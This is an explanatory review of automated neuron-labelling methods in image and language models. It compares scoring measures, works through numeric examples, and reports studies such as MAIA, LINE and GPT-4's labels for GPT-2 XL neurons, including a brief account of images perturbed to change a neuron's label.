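The low averages don't refute MILAN's best-known finds. Hernandez and colleagues used the labels to search for face neurons, then inspected every candidate by hand. They tested a group of text neurons by deleting some of them. Both conclusions depend more on these later checks than on the labels. Some neurons must also have scored well above average, since the standard deviation of MILAN's AUC was between 0.19 and 0.28 in every network.

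The scores matter more for a finding supported mainly by its label and a few example pictures, such as the neuron for "grass around animals". If most MILAN labels in a layer predict their neurons' responses poorly, a striking label needs its own test before anyone relies on it. CoSy would not settle this case, because an image generator prompted with "grass around animals" would probably produce animals in rough pasture, and the neuron would respond to those pictures whether it needs the animals or only the pasture.

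### Which scores fall when a label gets worse?

A score is only useful if it falls when a worse label replaces a good one. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring measures, including most of those used in earlier studies. They started with neurons whose best-matching concept they knew and a record of which inputs show that concept.

The missing labels test deleted a random half of the positive entries in the record, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test doubled the number of positive entries by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the neurons in both tests, with real neurons and with simulated ones.

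To see why many measures fail, suppose a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images and the neuron is active for exactly those 10.

| Record of the concept | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | AUC as in CoSy | Intersection over union | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| half the entries missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| twice as many entries | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

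When entries are missing, accuracy (the share of images on which the record and the neuron agree) barely changes, because nearly all the images neither show the concept nor activate the neuron. The AUC also barely changes, because only five of the 995 images that now count as ordinary activate the neuron. Both drops are smaller for rarer concepts.

Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 and AUPRC. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum). AUPRC summarises how precision and recall change together as the threshold moves.

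Precision, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, failed the extra labels test because its score did not fall for any neuron. Raters measure only precision when they judge whether a label fits a neuron's top-activating images, which is probably the most common human check. In 2017, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection labels in a check of this kind.

For the made-up pet neuron, the label "animal" is too broad, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow. The F1 scores are 1 for "pet", 0.8 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 0.5 for "cat", which is the same ranking as by intersection over union.

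CoSy could not reliably distinguish "dog" from "pet" for this neuron, because generated dogs would activate it about as strongly as generated pets. In the missing labels test, CoSy's version of AUC fell for only 53% of real neurons, and the mean difference fell for 60%. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this problem comes with using generated pictures. CoSy counts every ordinary photograph as not showing the concept, although some do, so it needs a measure that is hardly affected by missing entries, and such a measure will also hardly change when the label is too narrow. They suggest combining generated pictures with ratings of existing images, because the two methods would catch different mistakes.

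A low CoSy score is therefore more informative than a high one, as long as the generator can draw what the label describes. A bias towards narrow labels can't explain MILAN's poor results, but some of the high scores for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT may be for labels that cover only part of what the neuron responds to.

Passing both tests doesn't prove a measure is good, so the researchers also compared how well the measures match neurons with labels when the right answer is known. On a scale where 1 means every correct pair scores higher than every wrong one, correlation scored highest at 0.88. CoSy's AUC scored 0.76, the mean difference 0.70 and precision 0.67.

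### The snowy mountain neuron

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) tested labels for the 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier. They used photographs from the web, which avoid the problems of an image generator.

The labels came from Concept Induction, a method based on formal logic that Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, had earlier applied to another network. For each neuron, the researchers form a positive group of images that activate it strongly and a negative group that hardly activate it. In the newer study, the limits were 80% and 20% of the neuron's highest activation. The objects that people have annotated in each image connect it to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A program then searches for a description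 that fits the positive group and excludes the negative one:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not) ÷ all images in the two groups

Dalal and colleagues prefer this method to asking a language model because anyone can follow the steps that lead to a label. The method has far more classes to choose from than Network Dissection, but it still needs annotated objects to connect an image to those classes.

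To test each label, Sen Sarma and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and downloaded up to 100 pictures. They confirmed the label if the neuron responded to at least 80% of the pictures in a test set, which contained 80% of those downloaded. This confirmed 32 of the 64 labels, compared with 19 in the earlier network. They used the remaining pictures to test statistically whether each neuron responded more strongly to pictures found with its own label than to those found with other labels. This was true for 29 of the 32 neurons, all except those for cars, plants and fields.

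The 80% rule measures recall, so a label can pass even if the neuron responds to almost everything. One neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of snowy mountain pictures, but also for 53% of others. If one picture in ten shows a snowy mountain, only about 17% of the pictures that activate this neuron will show one. A "fence" neuron was active for 99% of fence pictures and 78% of others. The "crosswalk" neuron separated the two groups better, responding to 81% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of others. The paper defines the figure for other pictures in two slightly different ways, but its statistical test compares pictures found with different labels.

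The snowy mountain label looks better when we consider how strongly the neuron responds. In the pictures kept for the statistical test, its median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for everything else. The published medians suggest that the researchers counted any activation above zero as a response, so a higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms. The label seems to fit the neuron's strong activations much better than its weak ones, as with the Trump and Ghana neurons in CLIP.

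Some of the confirmed labels are odd. One neuron, labelled "broccoli, cheese", was active for 94% of the matching pictures and 39% of the others. A network trained to distinguish kitchens, streets and eight other kinds of scene is unlikely to need a detector for broccoli and cheese. The neuron may respond to food in general, or to the tables and plates around it. Testing it on pictures of other food would show whether the label is too narrow, but the pictures in this study came from searches for the neurons' own labels, few of which concern food.

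### Asking people about more than the top images

For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated labels with one of the measures that had passed their tests, which required people to judge images from a neuron's whole range of activation. They showed paid workers a label and fifteen images at a time and asked them to mark the images that fit. They then calculated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations.

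Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images would often contain no example at all. The researchers therefore chose images more often if the neuron was very active and SigLIP's score suggested that the label fitted. To compensate, they gave these images less weight, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection counted one tenth as much. Sampling this way reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

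Mistakes by the workers were a bigger problem than they might seem. In a trial with known answers, workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers corrected for this with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with an estimate of how common the concept is. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both mark an image, the chance that the image really shows the concept is

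0.87² × 0.01 ÷ (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%

They ran two versions of the analysis, one using 1% as the starting estimate for every image and the other using SigLIP's estimate for each image.

The study covered 100 random neurons in each of two networks and cost 72 cents per label. It left out MILAN, which had done badly in the automatic comparison, and included three newer programs. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to summarise the images that activate a neuron most. MAIA is an AI agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron. Linear Explanations compares a neuron's activations on all images, including weak activations, with SigLIP's estimates for each concept in a list. The table shows average correlations calculated using the 1% starting estimate, with those using SigLIP's starting estimate in brackets.

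| Program | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 (0.21) | 0.15 (0.24) |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.12 (0.19) |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 (0.17) | 0.07 (0.09) |
| MAIA | 0.12 (0.13) | 0.09 (0.15) |
| INVERT | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.08 (0.12) |

These correlations are low. At 0.24, whether an image fits the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in the neuron's activation, and at 0.15 it accounts for about 2%. Workers' mistakes probably lowered the figures somewhat, and even a correct yes-or-no label can't match every rise and fall in a neuron's activity. Still, a short label leaves out most of what these neurons do.

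Linear Explanations came first in both networks, and the researchers think this is because it was the only program designed to explain the full range of activations. The test's design also favoured it somewhat, because it uses SigLIP to choose labels by their correlation with activations. It can normally combine several concepts for one neuron, but the researchers limited it to one for a fair comparison. When it used human category labels instead of SigLIP, allowing several concepts raised its average for ResNet-50 in the automatic test from 0.18 to 0.29.

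The programs based on language models wrote some very accurate labels, but the quality varied more. The researchers suggest that these programs write labels that are too specific because they concentrate on the strongest activations. INVERT did about as well as CLIP-Dissect in CoSy but did worse than CLIP-Dissect here, which may be partly because CoSy's AUC is close to the measure that INVERT maximises.

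### Song titles, dates and coat pockets

All these programs label a neuron based on how it responds to a particular collection of inputs, and a different collection can lead to a different label. In the best-known example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most in each of four collections of text.

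The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of coats and bags. Someone who had seen sentences from only one of these sources could have confidently written a label that didn't fit the other two.

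Other neurons showed the same pattern. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different themes per neuron across the four collections. They also looked for themes in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had strongly activated a neuron or direction or were chosen at random. Two annotators agreed that there was a theme in 80% of the sets for neurons, 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, and 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a single neuron represents anything in particular.

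Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things, and the sentences furthest in any given direction are often close together, so they share a theme. The four collections occupy largely separate regions, so the furthest sentences in another collection lie in a different region and have a different theme.

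### A pool table or a horse?

Image networks have a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene classifier twice, each time with a different part of the Broden dataset. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one set of images and "horse" with the other, and neuron 257 was labelled "tent" and "bus". Other pairs of labels were compatible, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

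Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one set usually scored below Network Dissection's minimum of 0.04 on the other, which is evidence against these neurons responding to both things. The content of the images probably explains much of the difference. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one set and 0.5% in the other. Some of the changes may also occur because Network Dissection can only choose from a fixed list of concepts in each set, which would not affect a free-text label in the same way. The researchers recommend using images similar to the network's training images.

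MILAN's free-text labels can change even when the images look the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added imperceptible random noise to the images. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, this changed 29% of MILAN's labels and 6% of Network Dissection's. Stronger but still barely visible noise changed 42% and 18%.

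A MILAN label counted as changed if a language model rated the old and new wording as different enough. The researchers set the threshold by reading 500 pairs of labels, so some changes may only be paraphrases. MILAN may be more sensitive to the noise because it uses only fifteen images per neuron, so small changes in the ranking can replace several of them. The noise could also have affected the captioning model directly.

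Srivastava and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately change a neuron's label. By making small, calculated changes to 800 of 36,500 images, they turned MILAN's label for one neuron from "Buses" to "Beds" without changing the network. They point out that this could deceive an auditor who checks a company's model for bias using images the company supplies.

### How many images does a label need?

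Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a label's score on a sample of images can be from its true score. For precision, the margin of error is at most

√(ln(2 × number of candidate labels ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × number of activating images))

Here δ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small, and ln is the natural logarithm. With fifteen activating images, a single candidate label and a risk of 5%, the margin is 0.35, so a label that fits all fifteen images could have a true precision of only 65%. If a program chooses the best of 20,000 words, the margin grows to 0.67, because one of so many candidates is likely to fit by luck. With the same 20,000 words and 1,000 activating images, the margin is 0.08.

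The formula assumes that the images are a random sample, but top-activating images are the most extreme ones. It also requires a limited number of candidates, so it doesn't apply directly to a program like MILAN that can write any phrase. By the same logic, free text probably needs more images than a fixed list does, because more phrases can fit a small sample by chance.

Yan and colleagues also propose giving each neuron a set of possible labels instead of one. Their method draws many random samples from the image collection, labels the neuron separately for each, and combines the results into a set that has a known probability of containing the best label. This would reveal when a label depends on a handful of images. It might not reveal the problem with neuron 239, because if a collection contains many horses and hardly any pool tables, nearly every sample from it will too.

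## What have newer labelling tools found, and how was it checked?

Since 2024, labelling tools have found neurons and features for concepts including weightlifting, spider webs, clip art and the redness of skin photographs. Most of these tools test a label on new pictures before returning it, or compare the top-activating images with similar ones that hardly activate the neuron. But the new pictures mostly come from image generators, and a label that does well on those may do less well on photographs. The redness feature has the best evidence, because changing the colour of the photographs changed a cancer classifier's answers.

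### Fishing neurons in a satellite-image classifier

Describe-and-Dissect tests its labels once. A captioning model describes each of the neuron's top-activating images, including enlarged crops of the most active regions, and GPT-3.5 summarises the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each label. The program chooses a label by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron, and also by how closely they resemble the original top images. If a neuron responds to several things, the program can return several labels.

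The test improves the labels only a little. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which introduced the tool, reports that paid workers rated the labels 3.97 out of 5 on average with the test and 3.84 without it. The test changed one neuron's label from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". In a larger comparison on ResNet-50, workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best of four 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23%. The workers saw only each neuron's top ten images, so these ratings measure precision, not recall.

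The tool gave its strangest labels to neurons in a network that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land. In the network's last group of layers, 42% of the neurons had labels about fishing and 30% had labels about pink or purple. Deleting the fishing neurons did not change accuracy for any category. Deleting the pink and purple neurons reduced average accuracy from 95% to 24%, with accuracy falling to zero for six categories, including forests and pastures. The researchers conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task and that the colours are spurious correlations.

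The fishing labels may reflect the image collection more than the classifier. The collection included ordinary photographs as well as satellite images, so a neuron that never responds to satellite images could still have people fishing among its top images. "Fishing" would then correctly describe responses that never occur in normal use. Deleting the colour neurons shows that the classifier depends on them, but colour is a reasonable clue to what covers the ground. The researchers also give no result for deleting a random 30% of the neurons in this network, which might have done similar damage.

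### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

LINE starts with ten ImageNet category names, five that fit the neuron well and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a small language model reads the labels tried so far with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new label, and the neuron's average activation for those pictures becomes the label's score. In a final round, the language model proposes a broader label to cover the best three.

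For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The label "weightlifting" scored highest, above the broader "table-based exercise". LINE labelled another neuron "aquatic biome", while other programs had labelled it "snorkeling" or "coelenterate" (an old name for jellyfish, corals and their relatives).

A label that is missing from the ImageNet list isn't necessarily a new concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that a newly proposed label won for 25% of neurons on average, and for up to 44%. But LINE's label "weightlifting" extends a subject the list already covers with "dumbbell", and its "steam train" is little more than a rewording of ImageNet's "steam locomotive". Some proposals may also win by luck, since each score depends on only five pictures. The 25% figure shows that ImageNet's 1,000 category names are often not the best descriptions available, but it doesn't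 measure how many of the winning labels name something the list lacks altogether.

LINE can also miss concepts that are unlike those on its starting list. It failed to find the right label for a neuron that responds to graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting names. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding unexpected concepts, because these are the least likely to resemble anything on a list.

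### Is it fair to score these labels on generated pictures?

The CoSy test compares a neuron's activations for generated and ordinary pictures. On this test, LINE's AUC was up to 0.15 higher than the next-best program's in networks trained on ImageNet, and up to 0.05 higher in networks trained on scenes. The table shows averages for six networks, with 100 neurons from each. The last column uses only photographs and gives the correlation between a neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimates of how well the label fits. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results in two of the networks.

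| Program | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE and CoSy used the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage. If the generator nearly always draws dentists in white coats, LINE could label a white-coat neuron "dentist" and CoSy would give that wrong label a high score.

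Zaigrajew and colleagues checked this by giving LINE a different generator. Its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other programs, so the shared generator explains only part of the lead. However, two generators can share biases, and both might draw the white coat. The correlations on photographs avoid this problem. LINE came first or second on them in every network, although Describe-and-Dissect beat it in both scene classifiers. All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.047 means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

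### Bow ties and antelope horns

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) let the labelling program design its own experiments. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. It writes short programs to fetch the fifteen images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images or edit existing ones, and it can revise its label after each result.

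Editing images helps separate correlated features because it can change one feature and leave most of the picture alone. For one neuron, the top images suggested facial expressions, chins or neckties. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA tested each possibility separately, and adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response. In other experiments, it compared bow ties on a pet and on a child, and added antelope horns to a horse. A photo collection is unlikely to contain a horse with horns, so the top images alone could not have shown whether a neuron was responding to the horns or to the antelope.

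To test MAIA's labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues used 100 neurons from each of three models, one of them a CLIP model. MILAN labelled the same neurons, and human experts with access to MAIA's tools labelled a quarter of them. For each label, a language model wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for pictures that should not. The researchers pooled the prompts written for MAIA's, MILAN's and the experts' labels. A second language model then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least, and an image generator made pictures from them.

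Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one label mentions only trains, a competing label's prompts about dogs may produce some of the pictures that should not activate the neuron under that label. The test can't reveal a subject that all the labels missed. MAIA's labels led to stronger activations than MILAN's in all three models, and often to activations about as strong as those from the experts' labels. They did worse than CLIP-Dissect's in the later crowd-sourced study, which also covered weak activations.

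Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human guidance because it is prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples. To reduce the bias, they let it send pictures to a new instance of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to the earlier experiments.

Later agents have kept much of the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that uses a newer model and can refer to data from previous experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label sparse-autoencoder features, with up to 25 rounds of experiments. Its instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits at a time, so small samples are still a risk.

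### Subtracting the cat from the carton

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* compares existing images instead of creating new ones. It pairs each top-activating image with a similar one that activates the neuron only weakly, as in the example of the cats and cartons. Whatever appears in both images can't explain the difference in activation.

Bouanani and colleagues use these pairs twice. First, they show the top-activating images and their similar counterparts to a language model that accepts images, and ask what the first group has that the second lacks. One feature's top images show women in many settings, while the counterparts mostly show men. The model suggested labels about human activities when it saw only the top images, and labels about women when it also saw the counterparts.

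Second, they use the pairs to choose among the candidate labels. A CLIP-like model converts each image into a vector of length 1, and the method subtracts what the two images in a pair share:

v = p − γ (p · n) n

Here p is the vector for the activating image, n is the vector for its counterpart, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much to subtract. In a simplified example, the first entry of a vector stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". A picture of a cat in a carton might give p = (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" is the better label. A picture of a cat alone gives n = (0, 1), so p · n = 0.8. With γ = 1, v is (0.6, 0), and the best label is now "carton". The method averages v over all the pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose text vector best matches the average.

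In a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, the method labelled one feature "spider web", where other programs gave "spider". Nearly all the top images contain a spider, but one of the five strongest shows a web without one, and pictures generated from the spider labels did not activate the feature strongly. For a ResNet-50 neuron, the method gave "thatch palm" instead of "resort area". In a CLIP model for skin images, it labelled a feature "longitudinal nail streaks", where several other programs described the type of close-up photograph. The similar images were also that type of close-up, which counts against the other programs' description.

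Subtraction can also remove the right answer. The counterparts for an elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat, so the method removed most of what elephants share with other animals and returned "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 gave "African elephant". The problem was worse for the skin images, where the two groups had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original, which may contain little of the concept. For a neuron that responds specifically to cats in cartons, the method might instead subtract the cat and return only "carton".

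Averaged over four sets of 200 neurons or features, the method's labels had an AUC of 0.87 on generated pictures, level with Linear Explanations and ahead of CLIP-Dissect (0.84). On photographs, their average correlation was 0.24, about the same as CLIP-Dissect's and below the 0.28 of Linear Explanations. The method therefore seems to help more with a neuron's strongest responses than with its full range of activity. It also needs a collection that contains suitable counterparts, such as cats outside cartons to compare with cats in them.

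### Which features affect CLIP's answers?

A correct label doesn't show that a model uses the neuron or feature. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated how much each feature contributes to CLIP's match between a picture and a caption. They trained sparse autoencoders on the summary vector from the last layer of several CLIP models. Each autoencoder has 30,000 features, of which at most 64 can be active for one picture.

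A feature's contribution is the amount by which the match score would fall if its activation were zero. Calculating this separately for every feature would be slow, so they use the same kind of estimate as Schwettmann and colleagues did for GPT-J's neurons:

contribution ≈ activation × gradient

If a feature has an activation of 3 and the score rises by 0.02 per unit of activation (the gradient), its estimated contribution to the score is 0.06.

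An older method, the logit lens, considers only how well the feature's direction matches the caption. Dreyer and colleagues show that the gradient is roughly proportional to

match of feature with caption − score × match of feature with picture

The second term matters because the score depends on the direction of the picture's vector, not its length. Suppose a feature's match with the caption is 0.3 and the current score is 0.25. If the feature's match with the picture is 0.2, the result is 0.3 − (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.25. If it is 0.8, the picture's vector already points largely the same way as the feature, and the result is only 0.3 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.1.

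The researchers checked these estimates on 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories. They deleted the ten features with the highest contributions one at a time and measured how quickly the score fell. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the resulting curve. *From What to How* reports an area of about 17 for the new method, 20 for the logit lens and 25 for deleting active features in random order. These results support the method's ranking of features by their contribution to the score, but they don't test the features' labels.

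### Clip art, cranes and Egyptian cats

Dreyer and colleagues used two rules to find unexpected features. One selects features that contribute a lot but match none of the roughly 21,000 category names in a larger version of ImageNet. The features it selected included ones for clip art, scenes from video games, US states, watermarks, car logos, the letter O or number 0, and pairs of similar-looking objects.

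For these examples, however, the researchers used strong activation as a stand-in for contribution, because activation doesn't depend on a particular caption. In their deletion tests on two of the larger models, some very active features seemed to contribute nothing to the score, or even to lower it. The evidence that CLIP has a clip-art feature is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feature affects its answers. Many other features had no clear theme. In one model, the top images for most of the 17,455 features tested did not look much alike.

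The other rule looks for features that contribute more than expected. For each ImageNet category, the researchers recorded the features' contributions in photographs of that category. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP nevertheless matched well with the category's name, and calculated

z = (contribution in this picture − average contribution) ÷ standard deviation

They flagged features with a z above 3. In an invented example, a feature for building machinery contributes 0.001 on average to the word "crane" in photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it contributes 0.05 in a photograph of a building site, z is (0.05 − 0.001) / 0.002 = 24.5.

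A z above 3 is not strong evidence by itself. If each picture has 64 active features and their contributions follow a bell curve, about 8% of pictures would have a flagged feature by chance. The researchers therefore reviewed the flagged features by hand and sorted the failures into four kinds. The table also shows whether a fuller caption helped. The AUC here is the chance that a real picture of the category scores higher than a misleading one.

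| Cause of the mistake | Cases | Change in AUC with a fuller caption |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous word | 76 | +0.15 |
| compound noun | 78 | +0.06 |
| visible lettering | 21 | +0.12 |
| correlated feature | 57 | −0.01 |

"Crane" is ambiguous because it can mean a bird or a machine. "Egyptian cat" is a compound noun, which CLIP may match with pictures that fit only part of the name. Ambiguous words and compound nouns account for two-thirds of the 232 cases. The features behind these cases may respond to ordinary things, such as building machinery, and seem surprising because of the caption they support. This is consistent with the results for fuller captions, where clearer wording helped with ambiguous words but not with correlated features.

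### Redness and skin cancer

Dreyer and colleagues also applied the method to a CLIP model for skin images, on which they trained a simple classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink tones, and the classifier counted redness as evidence against melanoma.

The researchers tested this by making the photographs redder. The classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other skin marks rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as we would expect if it uses redness as evidence against melanoma. They then trained a second classifier with random shifts along the red direction in CLIP's output, so that redness became a less reliable clue. Extra redness lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points.

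The experiment gives good evidence that redness affects the classifier's answers. It gives weaker evidence that the feature is a background artefact, as the researchers describe it, because they changed the colour of the whole photograph, including the skin mark. Redness can also be a real medical sign. In the second classifier, one of the two features counted in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds to redness in the mark and not in the surrounding skin.

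## Have surprising neurons in language models fared better?

Surprising neurons in language models have generally fared no better than those in image models. When researchers tested the best-scoring automatic labels for GPT-2 XL, about half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its label. Neurons with labels about Bible verses and dates seemed to explain why a newer model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, but no later study appears to have confirmed this. The best-supported finds are groups of neurons that researchers identified by their effect on a model's answers.

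### GPT-4's labels for 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token.
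3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which becomes the label's score.

Most scores were low. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that they fell in deeper layers and averaged 0.147 in layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions (combinations of neurons) that were easy to label, and these averaged 0.718. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score.

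*Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports more than 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI describes most of these as "not very interesting" and says GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons. A high score is therefore a poor guide to surprising neurons. OpenAI also warns that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text. The themes of BERT's neurons similarly changed from one collection to another.

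The researchers picked out some unexpected neurons, including ones for similes, one for breaks in a pattern and one they called the "don't stop" neuron. They found the simile neurons by comparing each neuron's activations with a lookup table that predicts activation from the current token alone. Such a table would predict the same activation for "like" in "she swims like a fish" and "I like fish". If the real activations differ, the neuron must be responding to context. That doesn't prove that it detects similes, since it could respond to any comparison, such as "a car like mine".

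Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, based on what happens to GPT-2's output when the predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations ÷ change in output with the average activation)

A score of 1 means the label predicts the neuron well enough to leave the output unchanged, and 0 means it does no better than the average. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

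### Testing the best labels on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fit the label. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

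On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated the neuron (the neuron's recall), and 50% of the passages that activated the neuron fitted the label (its precision). Huang and colleagues swap these two names. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. The labels clearly contain some information, but they are wrong often enough that relying on them is risky.

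| Label | Fits and activates the neuron | Fits but does not activate it | Activates it but does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | a sentence about a website |
| colour words | "violet and pink" | "magenta" | a sentence about a bakery |
| reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | a sentence about a doorknob |

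The test counts any activation above zero, so a very weak response counts as much as a strong one. Since GPT-4 wrote the labels from the strongest activations, the labels might have done better with a higher threshold. But a higher threshold would not help a label for days of the week if the neuron is inactive on "Thursday".

Such labels could have scored above 0.8 because the original score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

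Many labels are also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both.

### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as their labels suggest. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers rerun it on the same sentence, but give the chosen neurons the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to "2001". This test is more informative than switching the neurons off, because the label predicts a specific new answer, not just a worse one.

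They used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 27% of all labels. For each task, they swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those that GPT-4's labels linked most confidently to the concept. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, though labels about numbers did better.

Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better than choosing them by label. In the first layer, the top 20% chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had an advantage because it used activations from the test sentences themselves, but the result shows that the layer contained influential neurons that the labels missed.

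The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Some of the labels could still be right, because a correctly labelled neuron may have too little influence by itself. The result can also depend on how the neurons are changed. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that switching off 50 neurons linked to grammatical gender in Spanish produced errors for 1% of words, while shifting the same neurons' values produced errors for 49%.

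### Bible verses and the number 9.11

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active while a language model answers a question. It groups them by their automatic labels and lets the user suppress a group. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, Monitor linked the mistake to neurons for Bible verses and dates. Suppressing neurons of this kind corrected the answer.

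The explanation is appealing because chapter 9, verse 11 comes after verse 8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. A user reports a similar success in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. Monitor showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two.

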